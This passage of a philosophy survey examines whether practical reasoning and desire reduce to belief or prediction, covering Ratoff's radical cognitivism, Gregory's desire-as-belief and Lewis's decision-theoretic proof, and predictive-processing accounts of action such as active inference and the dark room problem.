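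People often use forecasts of their own weakness to guard against it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that flawed people have responsibilities of "self-management", which means they should predict when they are liable to choose badly and do what they can to prevent it. A man who expects to put off a review can hand his phone to a colleague for the afternoon. Ratoff can call the man's forecast foresight, since the man doesn't expect it to make him procrastinate. But on this theory, deciding to hand over the phone is also a prediction, and if the man has always ignored his own precautions, he has evidence that he will ignore this one too.

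Ratoff doesn't discuss people who resolve to become unlike anyone they have known. Many of them have familiar goals. A woman from a family of drinkers may resolve to give up drinking for her children's sake, and she has known plenty of people who acted for their children's sake. But if everyone she knows who tried to stop drinking has failed, her evidence indicates that she will fail too. She may still be right to resolve to stop because so much depends on it, though the stakes are not in themselves evidence that she will succeed.

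A new end is even harder to account for. Suppose someone comes to think that the welfare of insects matters for its own sake, and has never heard of anyone pursuing it. Ratoff could describe this person's end as the good of others, which people have always pursued. That description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why she should predict that she will look after insects when nearly everyone in her evidence has ignored them.

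The companion paper, published as *Practical Reason as Theoretical Reason* (Ratoff 2024), defends the reduction of practical to theoretical reason as a whole. Its abstract doesn't mention ties or weakness of will, but its claims strictly limit how the view can handle them. According to the abstract, practical reasoning is "nothing over and above" predicting what one will do in light of evidence alone, and action has the same aim as theoretical reason, which is to believe the truth. If so, Tom can't break his tie just by picking a truck, and the woman who wants to stop drinking can't set aside her poor odds because stopping is worth it. The view can account for all deciding only if evidence can settle these cases too.

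### Predicting a choice while making it

A more general objection is that people can't treat their own choice as something to predict while they are making it. If Tom already knows that he will have a burrito, deciding whether to have one seems pointless. If he is only 60 per cent sure, that estimate seems useless, since he can change it to nearly 0 or 100 by making up his mind. Hieronymi traces a related idea to Kant, whose followers say that predicting and deciding belong to different standpoints that nobody can occupy at once, which would mean that deciding can't be a form of predicting.

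Hieronymi argues that someone can be certain of what he will do and still decide to do it. A man may be certain that he will marry his partner, for the same reasons that his best friend is certain, and it would be unreasonable for him not to make the decision because of that certainty. An opponent will say that he is certain only because he has already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement, so she is confident too. But the decision is momentous, and she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way her friend expects she will. She can gradually come to see them without forgetting her friend's prediction, and if anything she becomes surer that her friend was right.

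According to Hieronymi, the objection confuses what is certain with what is beyond one's control. Deciding whether to die someday is pointless because no decision would make a difference. Deciding whether to get a terminal illness is just as pointless for someone who has a 30 per cent chance of getting one and can do nothing to prevent it, even though the outcome is uncertain. The adoption, by contrast, is certain but depends on the woman's decision.

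The same reasoning seems to cover lesser degrees of confidence. If being certain doesn't stop her from choosing, being 60 per cent sure shouldn't either. Tom can overturn his estimate by making up his mind, which shows that the estimate is unstable but doesn't show that he can't have one.

Ratoff can welcome all of this, but the adoption case is also a problem for radical cognitivism. If deliberating were only predicting, the woman would have finished, since she is already sure that she will adopt. Ratoff could reply that her belief has the wrong content. She thinks that a belief she will form later will cause her to adopt, and she doesn't yet believe that she will adopt because of this very belief. That reply is consistent, but if she lies awake thinking about the child's needs and her own age, she is trying to work out whether adopting is a good idea. She doesn't seem to be investigating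 which of her beliefs will cause her to adopt.

### Would a theoretical practical reason have anything to do with action?

Fix argues that if practical reason were a kind of theoretical reason, practical judgements would have nothing to do with action. The argument targets what Fix calls intellectualism, the view that practical reason is theoretical reason about reasons to act, which Fix attributes to Wallace, Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon. They hold that reasons to act exist whatever anyone thinks about them, as trees do, and that the job of practical reason is to represent them accurately. On this view, a person makes up her mind twice. She judges what she ought to do, and then her will decides what to do.

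Fix argues that intellectualism fails because it assigns judging and deciding to separate capacities. If they are separate, Fix claims, nobody can act from a judgement. But something can be a reason for a person to act only if she can act from her awareness of it. So if intellectualism were true, there would be no reasons to act, and no branch of theoretical reason could be about them. An intellectualist will probably deny that separate capacities rule out acting from a judgement. Forecasting the weather and deciding what to wear seem to be separate capacities too, yet a forecast can inform the decision to take an umbrella. Fix's argument works only if acting from a judgement involves more than the judgement informing a decision.

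Ratoff isn't one of Fix's targets, and radical cognitivism doesn't divide the mind in this way. Tom's conclusion that he will eat a burrito is his decision to eat one, and it leads to movement without the help of a separate will. Tom's lunch even depends on his prediction, and he represents it as doing so. Fix regards this kind of dependence as distinctive of practical thought. When one cooks with one's partner in order to spend time with him, for example, what one is doing depends on thinking of it that way, and a sleepwalker who made the same movements wouldn't be doing it.

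Fix thinks such a thought goes well when the person makes real what she has in mind, while Ratoff thinks it goes well when it is true. Ratoff's view seems to favour caution, because someone who aimed only at true predictions about himself would do best to attempt nothing difficult. Ratoff can answer that Tom isn't free to predict whatever is safest. If his record shows that he takes on difficult things, he has to predict that he will take on more of them. This explains why an ambitious man stays ambitious, but not how he became ambitious.

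## Can desires be beliefs about what is good?

A cognitivist who reduces intentions but not desires to beliefs has completed only half of the reduction. On Velleman's early account, for example, Ana's belief that she will go shopping leads her to act only with the help of a desire to understand herself. Ratoff avoids this reliance by treating desires as predictions too. Other philosophers have proposed that a desire is a belief about value, so that to want something is to believe that it would be good or that one has a reason to bring it about.

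Alex Gregory defends the version about reasons in his book *Desire as Belief* (2021). His earlier paper *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017) states that to desire to do something is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it. A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of an action, and it need not be moral or decisive. If Ana wants to go shopping, she believes that something counts in favour of going, such as her empty cupboards. She can also want to stay at home, because she can believe that she has a reason to do that too.

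A review of the book in *Mind* explains the idea by comparing desire with disbelief. Disbelieving that it is raining seems to be just believing that it is not raining, rather than having a special attitude towards rain. Similarly, Gregory thinks that "desire" is a name for ordinary belief about one's own reasons.

Gregory argues that one state can have both of the opposite directions of fit attributed to beliefs and desires if each direction concerns a different proposition. Ana's desire to go shopping represents her as having a reason to go, and she should give it up if she has no such reason. It also disposes her to make a different proposition true, that she goes shopping. The two directions would contradict each other only if they concerned the same proposition.

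### Why identify desires with beliefs?

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis presents a challenge to Humeans in which a belief seems to move you against your desires. Your university department must choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and co-operative. Meane is quite the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You would much rather work with Neiss, but you vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good, all things considered. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate, which moved you without the enthusiasm you feel about Neiss.

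Gregory can accept both descriptions, because on his view the cold desire is the belief. He thinks this solves a familiar puzzle about moral motivation. It is plausible that moral judgements are beliefs, that they can move people to act, and that only desires can move people to act. These claims seem to conflict, but they are consistent if some beliefs are desires.

Gregory also wants to explain why desires respond to evidence. If someone offers you a spare plane ticket to China, you decide whether you want it by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather. If you want to vote for a party, a friend might change your mind by showing you that you have no good reason to. We should expect this if your desires are beliefs about your reasons.

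Another motive for treating desires as beliefs is to explain why acting on a desire can be rational. Suppose that Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan doesn't, although they would enjoy one equally. It seems to make more sense for Vernon to buy one. If his desire were only a disposition to buy milkshakes, it would explain why he bought one but not why it was sensible. Gregory (2022), in a summary of *Desire as Belief*, explains that being rational means responding as well as you can to the facts about your reasons. On this view, Vernon's desire is a belief that he has a reason to buy a milkshake, so he is rational by his own lights when he buys one.

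The *Mind* reviewer thinks this connects desire and rationality too closely. Someone might strongly want to buy a latte and only weakly want to spend the money on food for a homeless person. Gregory measures the strength of a desire by how weighty the person believes the reason to be, which suggests that, other things being equal, it is rational for her to buy the latte. Gregory can accept this if she thinks the latte matters more, since people can be rational and still wrong about their reasons. The harder case is someone who craves the latte more but thinks it matters less.

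### Lewis's proof

Lewis argued that a precise version of the claim that desires match beliefs about the good is inconsistent with standard decision theory. Let V(A) be how much a person values A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C(A) be her credence in A. Let G be the proposition that A is good. On the version that Lewis attacked, a rational person always satisfies this equation:

V(A) = C(G)

If a desire were a belief that something is good, and its strength were the person's confidence in that belief, then the strength of the desire would have to equal that confidence. This equation could also hold if the desire and the belief were separate attitudes that always matched in a rational person. Refuting the equation would therefore refute this form of the reduction, but defending it would not be enough to show that desires are beliefs.

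Lewis's first proof, from 1988, used some complicated algebra. His simpler proof of 1996 runs as follows, where C(G | A) is the person's credence in G on the supposition that A is true:

1. The equation holds for a rational person at all times, including after she learns something.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. Philosophers call this assumption Invariance.
3. When she learns that A is true, her new credence in G equals her old credence in G given A. This is the standard rule for updating credences, called conditionalisation.
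4. By steps 1 and 3, she values A at C(G | A) after learning that A is true. By step 2, this equals the value she gave it before, which was C(G). Therefore C(G | A) = C(G).

So A and G must be probabilistically independent, which means that learning that A is true must not change how likely she thinks it is that A is good. They must also stay independent whatever else she learns, which is impossible unless she is already certain about one of them.

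To see why, let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job, and G the proposition that his getting it would be good. You start out thinking that the four combinations of A and G being true or false are equally likely. Then a reliable colleague tells you that at least one of them is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three equally likely.

| Meane gets the job (A) | His getting it would be good (G) | Credence before | Credence after |
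|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, your credence in G was 1/2, and so was your credence in G given A. Now G is true in two of the three remaining combinations, so your credence in G is 2/3. But G is true in only one of the two combinations in which Meane gets the job, so your credence in G given A is still 1/2. According to the equation, you should now value his appointment at 2/3, and then at 1/2 once you learn that he got the job, whereas Invariance implies that learning this should make no difference to how much you value it.

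In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) give an example in which a person learns that A and G are not both true. With the same starting credences, her credence in G would then be 1/3, but her credence in G given A would be 0. Because the two numbers can be so far apart, requiring only that value and credence be nearly equal doesn't help.

The proof relies on the equation, Invariance, conditionalisation, and the possibility of learning something that mixes fact and value, as your colleague's remark does. It also assumes that "Meane's appointment is good" expresses the same proposition before and after you learn something.

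### Does learning that something is true change its value?

Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities described in complete detail, including what is good in them. He imagined that pain is the only good and that everyone is about to be in excruciating pain forever. Lewis thinks that pain is in fact bad, but he has to grant that this possibility would be good, because its description stipulates that pain is good. The value of a fully described possibility therefore doesn't depend on his opinions.

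Wolfgang Schwarz shows that Invariance follows if we define the value of A as the average value of the detailed possibilities in which A is true, weighted by how likely each is given A. Learning that A is true changes neither these values nor their weights.

Others think that decision theorists measure something different. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, argues that Invariance fails on the most common interpretations of desirability, and Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, develop the point against Lewis. Lewis's proof uses Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of A is usually understood as how welcome it would be to learn that A is true. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, learning that you will is hardly news. So as you become certain of something good, its value falls towards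 a neutral point, which is the value of learning something you already knew.

Economists similarly measure how much someone wants a thing by what she would give up to get it, and nobody would give up anything to make something true if she already knew it was true. Stefánsson and Bradley also cite Socrates, who claims in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't yet have.

This blocks the proof, but the equation has a strange consequence. Once you are certain that you will survive the day, you value surviving at the neutral point, so your credence that surviving is good must equal the neutral value. The same goes for everything else you are certain of, however wonderful or terrible. This makes sense if "good" means something like "better than I expected", but not if it has its ordinary meaning. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that your ranking of the possibilities from better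 to worse needn't change, since the numbers only measure how far each differs from what you expected. But then your supposed belief about goodness is partly a belief about your own expectations.

### Letting "good" vary, or separating it from the facts

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's proofs but deny that "A is good" must express the same proposition throughout. Perhaps when you call Meane's appointment good, you are saying that you approve of it, a view G. E. Moore called subjectivism. The proposition you express then depends on your state of mind, which changes when your colleague speaks. You now have a credence of 2/3 in the old proposition, but the equation concerns the new one.

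Lewis had anticipated this reply and found it "too easy". If we may choose a different proposition for each state of mind, we need only find one whose credence happens to match the value of A, and that proposition need not be the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that a reply can be easy and still succeed, and that some serious moral theories give "good" or "right" a meaning that varies with the agent's state of mind. For example, some consequentialists think that the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's own credences.

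One drawback is that people who seem to disagree may not be disagreeing. If I say that I approve of Meane's appointment and you say that you don't, we can both be right. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we could still argue usefully if we assumed that our minds work alike, since a difference in our attitudes would then be a sign that one of us had gone wrong.

Subjectivism creates a more serious problem for a reductionist. If believing that something is good is believing that one approves of it, and approving of it is a way of desiring it, then the belief is about a desire that already exists, so the desire can't consist in that belief.

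Bradley and List instead separate questions of fact from questions of value. They describe each possibility as a pair, with all the facts in one part and all the truths about what is good in the other, and they assume that a person's credences about the facts are independent of her credences about what is good. Suppose also that each claim about goodness is purely evaluative. Then learning only facts, such as who got the job, doesn't change her credences about what is good. They prove that under these assumptions the equation and Invariance are consistent for factual propositions.

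This works because the construction excludes remarks like your colleague's, which mix fact and value. It also prevents factual discoveries from counting as evidence about fundamental questions of value, so if a wise friend tells you that solitude is worth more than you think, her saying so shouldn't affect your view of it. That fits badly with Gregory's idea that desires respond to evidence. Bradley and List don't claim that facts and values can always be separated like this. They think we have no reason to accept Invariance where the two can't be separated, because it would be no surprise if learning that something is true changed our view of how good it is.

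John Broome changes the equation itself. According to Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, a rational person desires something to a degree equal to its expected goodness. If the world can be good to various degrees *i*, and G*ᵢ* is the proposition that it is good to degree *i*, then:

V(A) = Σ *i* × C(G*ᵢ* | A)

Suppose for simplicity that, if Meane gets the job, the world will be good to degree 1 if his getting it is good and 0 otherwise. Broome's formula then gives his appointment a value of 1/2 after your colleague's remark, and still 1/2 after you learn that he got the job. This avoids the contradiction because the formula uses credences conditional on his getting the job from the start.

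But both sides can accept Broome's formula. A Humean can say that how good the world is depends ultimately on what people desire, and an anti-Humean can deny this. The formula describes how a rational person's desires match her expectations, but it doesn't settle whether those desires are beliefs.

### How much and how sure

Stefánsson and Bradley have another objection to Lewis's equation, which doesn't depend on Invariance. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and just as certain about Bob. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If the equation were right, your credence that saving both would be good would have to be about twice your credence that saving Ann would be good. Since no credence can be higher than 1, you could be at most about 50 per cent confident that saving Ann would be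 good. If six friends fell overboard, you could be at most about 17 per cent confident about each.

The equation fails here because it doesn't distinguish how good something is from how sure you are that it is good. Gregory avoids this mistake because he measures the strength of a desire by how strong you believe your reason is. You can be certain that you have a small reason to buy a scarf, and so want one only slightly.

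Even so, Lewis's proof could still apply to Gregory's theory. People are often unsure how weighty their reasons are, and a natural way to allow for this is to average the possible weights according to how likely each is. Lewis gave a similar argument against a version of the equation with many degrees of goodness. Gregory's 2017 paper leaves the proof aside. He could draw on *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (Byrne and Hájek 1997), which proves a stronger version of the result but suggests that it may apply only to "hyper-idealised" rational agents. Real people don't have a precise credence in every proposition. But if the theory were true only of people who fall short of ideal rationality, Gregory could no longer use it to explain why it is rational to act on desires.

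### Believing without wanting

Many people seem to believe they have good reasons to do things they don't want to do. Gregory imagines Sarah, who says that she has good reasons to give to charity but that she doesn't want to. He suggests that "I don't want to" often means "I want not to". If so, Sarah wants to give and also wants not to, just as she believes she has reasons for each.

Another of Gregory's characters, Tabatha, insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist. Yet when she phones the surgery, she may say, "I want to see the dentist today, please." Gregory argues that she doesn't want the pain but does want the visit, all things considered.

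Sally knows she has excellent reasons to stop smoking but doesn't stop. Gregory thinks she wants to stop, which is why her situation is so frustrating, but lacks the motivation. Desires have the power to motivate people, he says, just as beer has the power to make them drunk, but neither power always takes effect. He also thinks that depressed people who see reasons to act but feel no motivation still want to act.

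That is convincing about Sally, who would probably say that she wants to stop, but less convincing about someone who has been so depressed for years that nothing she believes worthwhile motivates her. She may say that she used to want things and no longer does. On Gregory's theory, she still has all her desires unless she has changed her mind about her reasons.

The *Mind* reviewer offers another case. Kunal is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at the soup kitchen, but he thinks he has most reason to help, so he goes. He doesn't deny having some desire to help, but he presents his belief about his reasons as what mainly moves him. Gregory can say that this belief is a strong desire of Lewis's cold kind. The reviewer suspects that this will appeal only to people who already accept that only desire can move anyone. For others, it is simpler to say that Kunal's belief moved him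 although he didn't much want to go.

### Wanting without believing

People also seem to want things that they think worthless or bad. Velleman's example is Satan, who wants to do things precisely because they are bad. Gregory replies that Satan thinks he has reasons to do bad things, even though he doesn't think they are good. This is one advantage of defining desires as beliefs about reasons instead of beliefs about goodness.

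Hunger is a more ordinary difficulty for the view that desires are beliefs, because people seem to get hungry whatever they believe. Gregory separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat, and someone who isn't hungry may still want dessert for its taste. Usually people want to eat because they take their hunger to be a reason to eat.

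Addiction is harder to explain. Amy believes she has very little reason to take heroin but craves it intensely. Gregory suggests that her weak desire may be motivating her far more than it should, that a primitive drive may be moving her instead of a desire, or that both may be happening while she also has a genuine desire to avoid withdrawal.

The *Mind* reviewer offers a case to block such replies. On a very hot day, a man sees a vat of creamy red paint that reminds him of a strawberry smoothie. He feels strongly inclined to drink it, although he knows it would taste awful and is convinced he has no reason to. His inclination makes sense given how delicious the paint looks, so it isn't a blind urge like Amy's.

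Gregory (2021) allows that people can hold conflicting beliefs, and that a belief can persist after conscious reflection has rejected it. For example, someone may sincerely say that men and women are intellectual equals but continue to act as if they weren't. But the man at the vat would have to believe both that he has no reason to drink the paint and that he has a weighty one, and the reviewer doubts that he is so incoherent.

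The reviewer is inclined to say that the paint *appears* to the man to be worth drinking, as a stick in water appears bent to someone who knows it is straight. Some philosophers think all desires are appearances of this kind. Gregory objects that people's desires usually follow their beliefs instead. A trailer once made *The King's Speech* look excruciatingly dull to him, but critics and friends had told him it was excellent, so he wanted to see it.

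Both examples are persuasive, which suggests that people use "want" for more than one kind of state. Gregory may reasonably reserve "desire" for the kind that follows belief. But a radical cognitivist can't set the other kinds aside so easily, because radical cognitivism claims that every state that moves people to act is a belief. If a drive moves Amy to take heroin, or an appearance moves someone to sip paint, then some of what moves people isn't belief, even if Gregory is right about desires.

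Infants and animals raise the same problem. A cat seems to want milk, but it is hard to believe that the cat has views about its reasons. In his 2017 paper, Gregory offers two replies. We could credit the cat with a minimal idea of a reason, just as we credit it with a minimal idea of milk, or we could say that it has only drives. He suggests that the first reply may suit chimpanzees and the second salmon, and that similar points apply to very young children.

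According to the *Mind* reviewer, Gregory argues in the book that a state counts as a belief about reasons because of its role in thought, such as responding to reasoning about means and ends. On his view, many animals have states that only approximate this, so they have something like desires without quite having them. That may be right about cats, but if a one-year-old reaches for a biscuit because of a drive, she acquires desires only later, when she can think about reasons. Gregory then needs to explain what happens to the drive. If it keeps moving her towards biscuits once she believes she has a reason to eat them, the belief may not fully explain why she reaches for them.

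### Are intentions desires joined to beliefs?

Some philosophers try to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs together, without reducing desires to beliefs. They can start from Davidson's early account, which explained the intention behind an action in terms of a desire and a belief.

Davidson gave up this view because people can intend to do things they haven't begun to do. But that shows only that an intention can't be a way of describing an action already under way. On Monday Ana already wants full cupboards and believes that a trip to the shop will fill them, so a reductionist can say that this desire and belief together make up her intention to go on Wednesday. More recent defenders of reducing intentions to desires and beliefs about means include Michael Ridge and Neil Sinhababu.

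Such a reduction easily explains why anyone who acts with an intention wants the end and believes that her action is a means to it. It also distinguishes intention from foresight. Ana expects to get wet on Wednesday, but she doesn't intend to, because she doesn't want to get wet and doesn't think it will help fill her cupboards. The reduction also allows the forgetful cyclist to intend to stop at the bookstore without believing that he will, since he need only want to stop and believe that turning left is the way to do it.

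Bratman's point about commitment counts against the reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intention as "not merely predominant desire". On Monday, Ana may want to go shopping on Wednesday more than anything else she could do that day, and may know how to get to the shop, but wait to see the forecast before deciding. When she then decides to go, her desire may be no stronger than before, and her beliefs about how to get there may not have changed.

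The two identical tins of soup are a problem for this reduction too, since Ana can decide to take the left one without wanting it more than the right one. A reductionist could add another desire, such as a desire to stick to whichever tin she has picked. But this assumes she has already picked one, and picking is what the reductionist was trying to explain.

Someone who accepted both this reduction and Gregory's theory could say that intentions consist of beliefs about reasons and means, rather than predictions of what one will do. Bratman's objection would still apply, because Ana can believe that she has more reason to go shopping than to do anything else, and know how to get to the shops, without having decided to go.

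## Does the brain store its goals as predictions?

Ratoff proposes that Tom's muscles contract because he predicts that they will. Some neuroscientists have reached a similar view through predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by reducing the difference between its predictions and its sensory input. According to the boldest version of the theory, the signals that move the body and the goals people pursue are both predictions.

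The theory began with perception. Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that the signals from the eye contain much less than people see. The same patch on the retina could come from a small cup nearby or a large one further off, so the brain has to infer which is more likely. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) describes how a hierarchy of brain areas might do this. Higher areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back only the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and what arrived. When someone reads, the brain uses the meaning of a phrase to predict words, the words to predict letters, and the letters to predict lines and edges. If an error comes back, the higher area revises its guess.

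How far the brain revises its guess depends on the error's precision, which is the weight the brain gives the error based on how reliable it seems. If Ana thinks a friend is abroad, she should change her mind if she meets him face to face, but not if she glimpses someone like him in thick fog. So far, the brain's predictions behave as beliefs should.

### From predicting a movement to making it

The brain can get rid of a mismatch between a prediction and sensory input in two ways. It can change the prediction, or it can move the body to change the input. Active inference extends predictive processing to include the second way.

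Suppose Ana's hand is resting on the table and she reaches for her coffee. On the conventional view, her motor cortex sends commands to her muscles. Adams and colleagues propose that it instead predicts the sensations her muscles and joints would produce if her hand were already moving toward the cup. Her spinal cord compares this prediction with the actual signals from her muscles. The error activates the nerve cells that contract the muscles, and her arm moves until the signals match the prediction.

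The spinal cord does something similar when a doctor taps a patient's knee. The tap stretches a muscle, receptors in the muscle signal the stretch, and a reflex contracts the muscle to undo it. Adams and colleagues think voluntary movement uses the same reflex. The brain only has to change which sensations the reflex works to produce, much as someone warms a room by turning up the thermostat.

Adams and colleagues draw their main evidence from anatomy. In the visual system, connections that carry signals up from the eye tend to drive the cells they reach, while connections running back down spread more widely and tend to modulate existing activity. If motor cortex issued commands, its downward connections should be of the driving kind. Adams and colleagues find that these connections mostly resemble the modulating kind, as expected if they carry predictions. They also cite experiments that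 stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys. Whether the biceps or the triceps responded depended on how far the arm was already bent, and half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place wherever it had started. Because the stimulation was artificial, these results may not show how the cortex normally works.

These findings suggest that motor cortex specifies where the arm should end up and the spinal cord works out the details. But a signal can specify a result without predicting it, as a thermostat's dial does with temperature. Adams and colleagues discuss a close rival to their theory, threshold control theory, in which signals from the brain set the position at which muscles begin to respond, and that position isn't a prediction. The evidence therefore counts more clearly against the view that the brain sends detailed commands to individual muscles than for the view that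 its goals are beliefs.

### Ignoring the evidence that the arm is still

When Ana's brain predicts that her hand is moving towards the cup, the prediction is false. Signals from her muscles and skin indicate that the hand is still on the table. If her brain used these signals to correct the prediction, as it does in perception, she would not move her hand. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013) argue in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* that the brain must therefore lower the precision of these signals, giving them less weight, while it starts a movement.

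Brown and colleagues illustrated this with a computer simulation. They gave a simulated subject the expectation that it was pushing on something and varied how strongly it discounted its own sensations while it pushed. At a setting of 6, it pushed normally. At 2, the evidence that nothing was happening outweighed the expectation, and the push largely failed. They suggest that something like this happens to athletes who "choke" under pressure because they attend too closely to their own movements.

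People seem to discount sensations that they cause themselves. They find it almost impossible to tickle themselves, for example. In one task, a person feels a force and then tries to reproduce it. People press harder when they press directly on themselves than when they use a robot to press on them, which suggests that their own push feels weaker to them. People with schizophrenia show less of this effect, so they match the force more accurately.

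An older explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of its own motor commands and subtracts them from sensation. Brown and colleagues object that people who are moving also become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies, which the brain would not predict from its motor commands. The effect can begin 400 milliseconds before the movement. This favours their view that the brain turns down sensation in general so that a movement can start.

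If they are right, the prediction that moves Ana's hand is quite unlike an ordinary belief. If she believes that her keys are in her coat and finds the pocket empty, she should stop believing it. She may reasonably discount what she sees in fog, but only because fog makes her eyesight unreliable. The signals from her resting hand are reliable, and her brain discounts them because she couldn't move otherwise. That is a practical reason, unrelated to their accuracy, so the prediction is either a very bad belief or not a belief at all.

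Velleman's account of self-fulfilling beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty. He thinks people may believe something before the evidence supports it if believing it will make it true. But Ana's belief on Monday that she will go shopping on Wednesday is about the future, so it doesn't conflict with her sitting on the sofa then. The prediction about her hand has to conflict with what she feels now, because that conflict moves the hand. So even if predictive processing is right about muscles, it doesn't follow that people's plans work the same way.

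### Do desires disappear?

Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most responsible for active inference, applies it to far more than muscles. In *What is value* (2012), Friston, Adams and Montague argue that value is a kind of evidence, in the technical sense of how probable a creature's model of the world makes its observations. In standard models of choice, each situation has a reward, and a creature acts to collect as much reward as it can. Friston and his colleagues replace the rewards with prior beliefs, which are the creature's expectations, before it observes anything, about the situations it will occupy. The creature then acts to observe what those beliefs make probable. For example, an animal whose model represents it as well fed gets evidence for the model by eating.

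Friston and colleagues object that the standard approach is circular, because it explains good choices as those that maximise value, and value turns out to be whatever good choices maximise. They also argue that prior beliefs can reproduce any behaviour that rewards can make optimal. This generality makes their approach harder to test, because if every set of rewards has an equivalent set of beliefs, we can't tell from an animal's choices which of the two its brain contains.

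Some defenders of the theory welcome what they call a "desert landscape", a picture of the mind in which predictions replace goals, drives and rewards. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark (not the Clark who proposed directive beliefs) reduces desires to webs of prior beliefs, some of which can bring about action, but he denies that this eliminates them. In an example of his that Sun and Firestone (2020) quote in *The Dark Room Problem*, a desire for a glass of water is a prediction that one is drinking water now. The prediction produces errors, which one removes by drinking.

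Yon, Heyes and Press (2020) argue in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* that a single state can't serve as both a belief and a desire. As Ana reaches for her cup, she needs to track both where her hand is and where she wants it to be. If her brain stores the goal as a prediction that her hand is at the cup, giving more weight to that prediction means giving less weight to the evidence of where her hand is. Yet people can watch their hands while reaching and correct the movement if something disturbs it.

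A defender could answer that the brain discounts what Ana feels in her arm but not what she sees. This is plausible, but it implies that her brain keeps a separate record of where her hand is. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish how things are from how the person wants them to be, but they deny that this could be true of every level. The debate continues, and most of the research concerns hand movements and vision, according to *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026), which applies the theory to speech.

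Yon and colleagues also mention drug users who feel compelled to take a drug they expect to give them no pleasure. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Such cases refute the view that wanting something is expecting to enjoy it or expecting it to work. They are less of a problem for Andy Clark, who can say that the drug user predicts taking the drug whether or not he predicts enjoying it. But a drug user whose family has locked him in may sincerely predict that he won't take the drug that evening and still crave it. Clark would then have to say that the drug user makes two opposite predictions about the same evening, only one of which is affected by the locked door.

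### Why not stay in a dark room?

If creatures only want to avoid prediction errors, it seems they could do so by finding a dark, silent room and staying there, since nothing in it would surprise them. Sun and Firestone point out that people find such conditions unbearable after a while.

Hunger would not obviously drive anyone out of a dark room, because it is easy to predict there. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying in the room and foreseeing exactly what will happen: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". To explain why he would leave, defenders of the theory have to show why hunger produces prediction errors, not merely that it is unpleasant.

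Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply that a creature that minimises its errors over the long term will be curious, exploring now because what it learns will help it predict better later. That would explain why someone leaves the room, but not everything people do outside it. Sun and Firestone cite dancing, riding rollercoasters and donating to charity, none of which seems to make people better at predicting.

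Friston's own reply is that a dark room would surprise people after all, because they don't expect to be in one. In his theory, the surprise of an observation *s* depends on a creature's model *m*:

surprise = −ln P(*s* | *m*)

An observation is more surprising the less probable the model makes it. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) explains that evolution can build expectations into the model, such as the expectation of not being dehydrated. A person shut in a dark room would therefore be very surprised in this sense, however monotonous the room was. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might find the same room quite normal.

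This answers the original objection, since a creature with such expectations can reduce its prediction errors by leaving. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) calls the objection "easily dismissed" for this reason. Sun and Firestone accept that the reply explains why people leave the room, but they worry that it could explain anything. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behaviour by reinforcement. When people did things that nobody rewarded, such as talking to themselves, Skinner said they were reinforcing themselves. Noam Chomsky replied that this was either false or so empty that it fitted any behaviour. Similarly, a theorist could say that people dance because they predict they won't keep still, and that they give to charity because they predict they will do good.

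Such claims would be less empty if we found out independently what a creature expects. But then the expectations that supposedly drive people out of dark rooms look odd. Suppose a prisoner has been hungry every day for a month. He has excellent evidence that he will be hungry tomorrow, and would say so if asked, but this doesn't weaken his desire for food. If the desire is an expectation that he will be fed, it has persisted despite a month of evidence against it.

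Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, explain this in terms of precision. They think some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth, so evidence hardly affects them. Other predictions gain precision when someone repeats an action until it becomes a habit, or when a child adopts the expectations of parents and friends. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, similarly start from the idea that the brain gives some predictions priority, and call these "first priors".

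Klein objects that such views need these predictions to be both stubborn and flexible (summarised in Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum 2024, *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*). Suppose a woman drinks because she predicts that she drinks water when she is thirsty. The prediction has to survive long periods when she is thirsty and has nothing to drink, or she would learn to expect thirst and stop looking for water. But it must change at once when she hears that the water is contaminated. Adding exceptions to the prediction doesn't help much, because she would need endless exceptions for poison, religious fasts, hunger strikes and so on. It is simpler to say that her beliefs about water and thirst haven't changed, but she no longer wants this water.

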